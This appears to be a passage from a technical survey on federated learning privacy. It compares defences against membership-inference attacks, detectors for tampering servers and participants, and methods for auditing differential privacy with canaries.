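The table gives the share of members that three attacks found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, when five of ten participants used a defence. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with 46% test accuracy. Mixup trains on blends of images. The FedMIA column shows whichever version of that attack was stronger without a defence, and SeqMIA is another attack that follows the model over many rounds.

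| Defence | Loss series | FedMIA | SeqMIA | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.5% | 12.4% | 10.6% | – |
| DP-SGD | 16.9% | 0.2% | 15.7% | −5 points |
| Mixup | 13.6% | 14.9% | 1.2% | −6 points |
| CoFedMID | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | −3 points |

CoFedMID is the only defence in the table that works against all three attacks, but its comparison with DP-SGD is hard to interpret. When all ten participants used DP-SGD, SeqMIA had an AUC of 0.98. The cap on accuracy also applies to the AUC, so an AUC this high requires an ε of at least 3.9, unless the members and non-members differed in some other way. The DP-SGD baseline therefore probably provides only weak differential privacy.

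The coalition was less successful against an attacker who knew about it and attacked the average of its members' models. FedMIA identified 5.4% of the training examples in this setting, up from 1.5% without the defence, although its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.55. The defence also assumes that the coalition's members and coordinator are honest. *United We Defend* leaves attacks that poison training to future work and doesn't prove a limit on how well future attacks could do.

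### Detecting active attackers

An active attacker has to change something, so the attack may be detectable. Gomes and colleagues (2025) designed a detector that participants run to check for attacks by the server. At the start of each round, a participant compares the distribution of each hidden unit's weights with the distribution from the previous round. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the participant restores the old weights and continues training.

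In tests on photographs of celebrities and on phone users' answers to permission requests, the defence detected nearly 100% of attacks with almost no false alarms. Restoring the weights left the attacks no better than guessing. Comparing each unit with its own past therefore seems to expose parameters designed for an attack, even when the altered weights look ordinary on their own.

The test conditions favoured detection, because both attacks infer a hidden attribute by planting a specially trained unit, and the main results use thresholds chosen with knowledge of the attacks. In early rounds, weights also change a lot without an attack, so a low threshold causes many false alarms. Gomes and colleagues did not test gradient ascent, which spreads its changes over the whole network and might be harder to detect. They expect that subtler changes could go unnoticed.

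In Kuehne-Schlinkert's method, from October 2026, a trusted server checks the participants. In each round, the server sends every participant a secret batch of 16 records and asks for a fingerprint of the gradient on that batch. A participant that has altered its copy of the model returns the wrong fingerprint. Different computers round numbers differently, so the server allows up to 5% of the fingerprint's blocks to be wrong. Fingerprints from honest machines differed by at most 3.2% when no graphics processors were used, while attackers' fingerprints on CIFAR-10 differed by at least 65%.

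The check detected two kinds of active attack, one a form of gradient ascent, in all 48 cases without flagging an honest participant. It took the server 32 milliseconds per round. But it checks the gradient on the secret batch, not the upload, so it detects only attackers who use the altered model to answer. It detected none of the same attackers when they kept their tampering separate from the computation that the server checks.

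Neither detector protects against passive attackers. A server that only reads uploads doesn't change the weights, so there is nothing for the participants' detector to find. A participant that only reads the shared model still returns the correct fingerprint. Kuehne-Schlinkert tried to catch such participants by the extra time they take. Comparing each participant's times with its own earlier ones never caught the attacker. Comparing times across participants did, but with 200 milliseconds of simulated network variation, it also flagged half of the honest ones. False-alarm rates varied even between identical runs on one idle machine.

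### Why auditors want white-box access

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on leakage, while an audit gives a lower limit, because ε must be large enough to allow the attack's observed success. Ignoring δ, ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR), where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) first tested a black-box attack on CIFAR-10 models with a proven privacy limit of ε = 4. Over 1,000 trials, the attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. These rates imply an ε of 2.1, but after allowing for sampling error, they could claim only 0.31. They then gave the attacker more power in stages. Once it could choose the whole dataset and insert gradients directly, the measured leakage matched the proven limit. The low first figure was therefore due to a weak attack and too few trials,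 so it was not evidence that the proof was too pessimistic.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues developed a white-box audit that needs much less computation than earlier ones. The auditor plants a gradient, called a canary, that has length C and is zero for all parameters but one. At each training step, the auditor computes the inner product of the canary with two noisy gradients, one that includes the canary and one that does not. After rescaling, the results vary around 1 and 0 respectively. Each step therefore provides an observation, whereas a black-box audit yields only one per trained model, so two training runs are enough.

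They also use the known shape of the noise. Suppose an attack on a single noisy gradient has a true-positive rate of 31% and a false-positive rate of 23%. The ratio of these rates gives an ε of only 0.3. But two normal distributions with these error rates must be about 0.25 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 1. In one test, this method gave a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, while the ratio method needed 100 million. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues also report tight estimates on ordinary datasets, and they found bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed.

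In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a white-box auditor sees the internal state of training, such as every noisy gradient, while an auditor who sees only the final model counts as black-box. "White-box" therefore implies more access here than it does for an attacker who downloads a model. The advantage of white-box audits is thus relevant to federated learning, where the server sees updates, but it doesn't show that a finished model's parameters reveal more than its outputs.

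Black-box audits have also improved. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the model's starting parameters to make leakage as visible as possible. With a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 for models trained on 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 for models trained on the full datasets.

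Other auditors plant many canaries in a single training run, and *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) uses 10,000. The choice of canary matters a lot. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), models trained with very little noise performed as well as non-private ones, and only synthetic canaries gave a clear sign of memorisation.

An audit can measure more leakage than the stated ε allows even when the code has no bugs. Developers often state ε for adding or removing one record. Replacing a record combines a removal and an addition, so it can double ε. *Beyond Membership* (2025) used pairs of crafted gradients and measured leakage above the add/remove limit on Purchase100. The caps on attack accuracy also depend on this distinction, because a test with a fixed number of training records replaces the target with another record instead of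 only removing it.

A low audit result is harder to interpret. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious records during training, and they prove that the original privacy guarantee still holds. In some tests, existing audits then measured an ε close to 0, and the model lost little accuracy. They accept that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than the proof allows, or current audits can't detect what it leaks.
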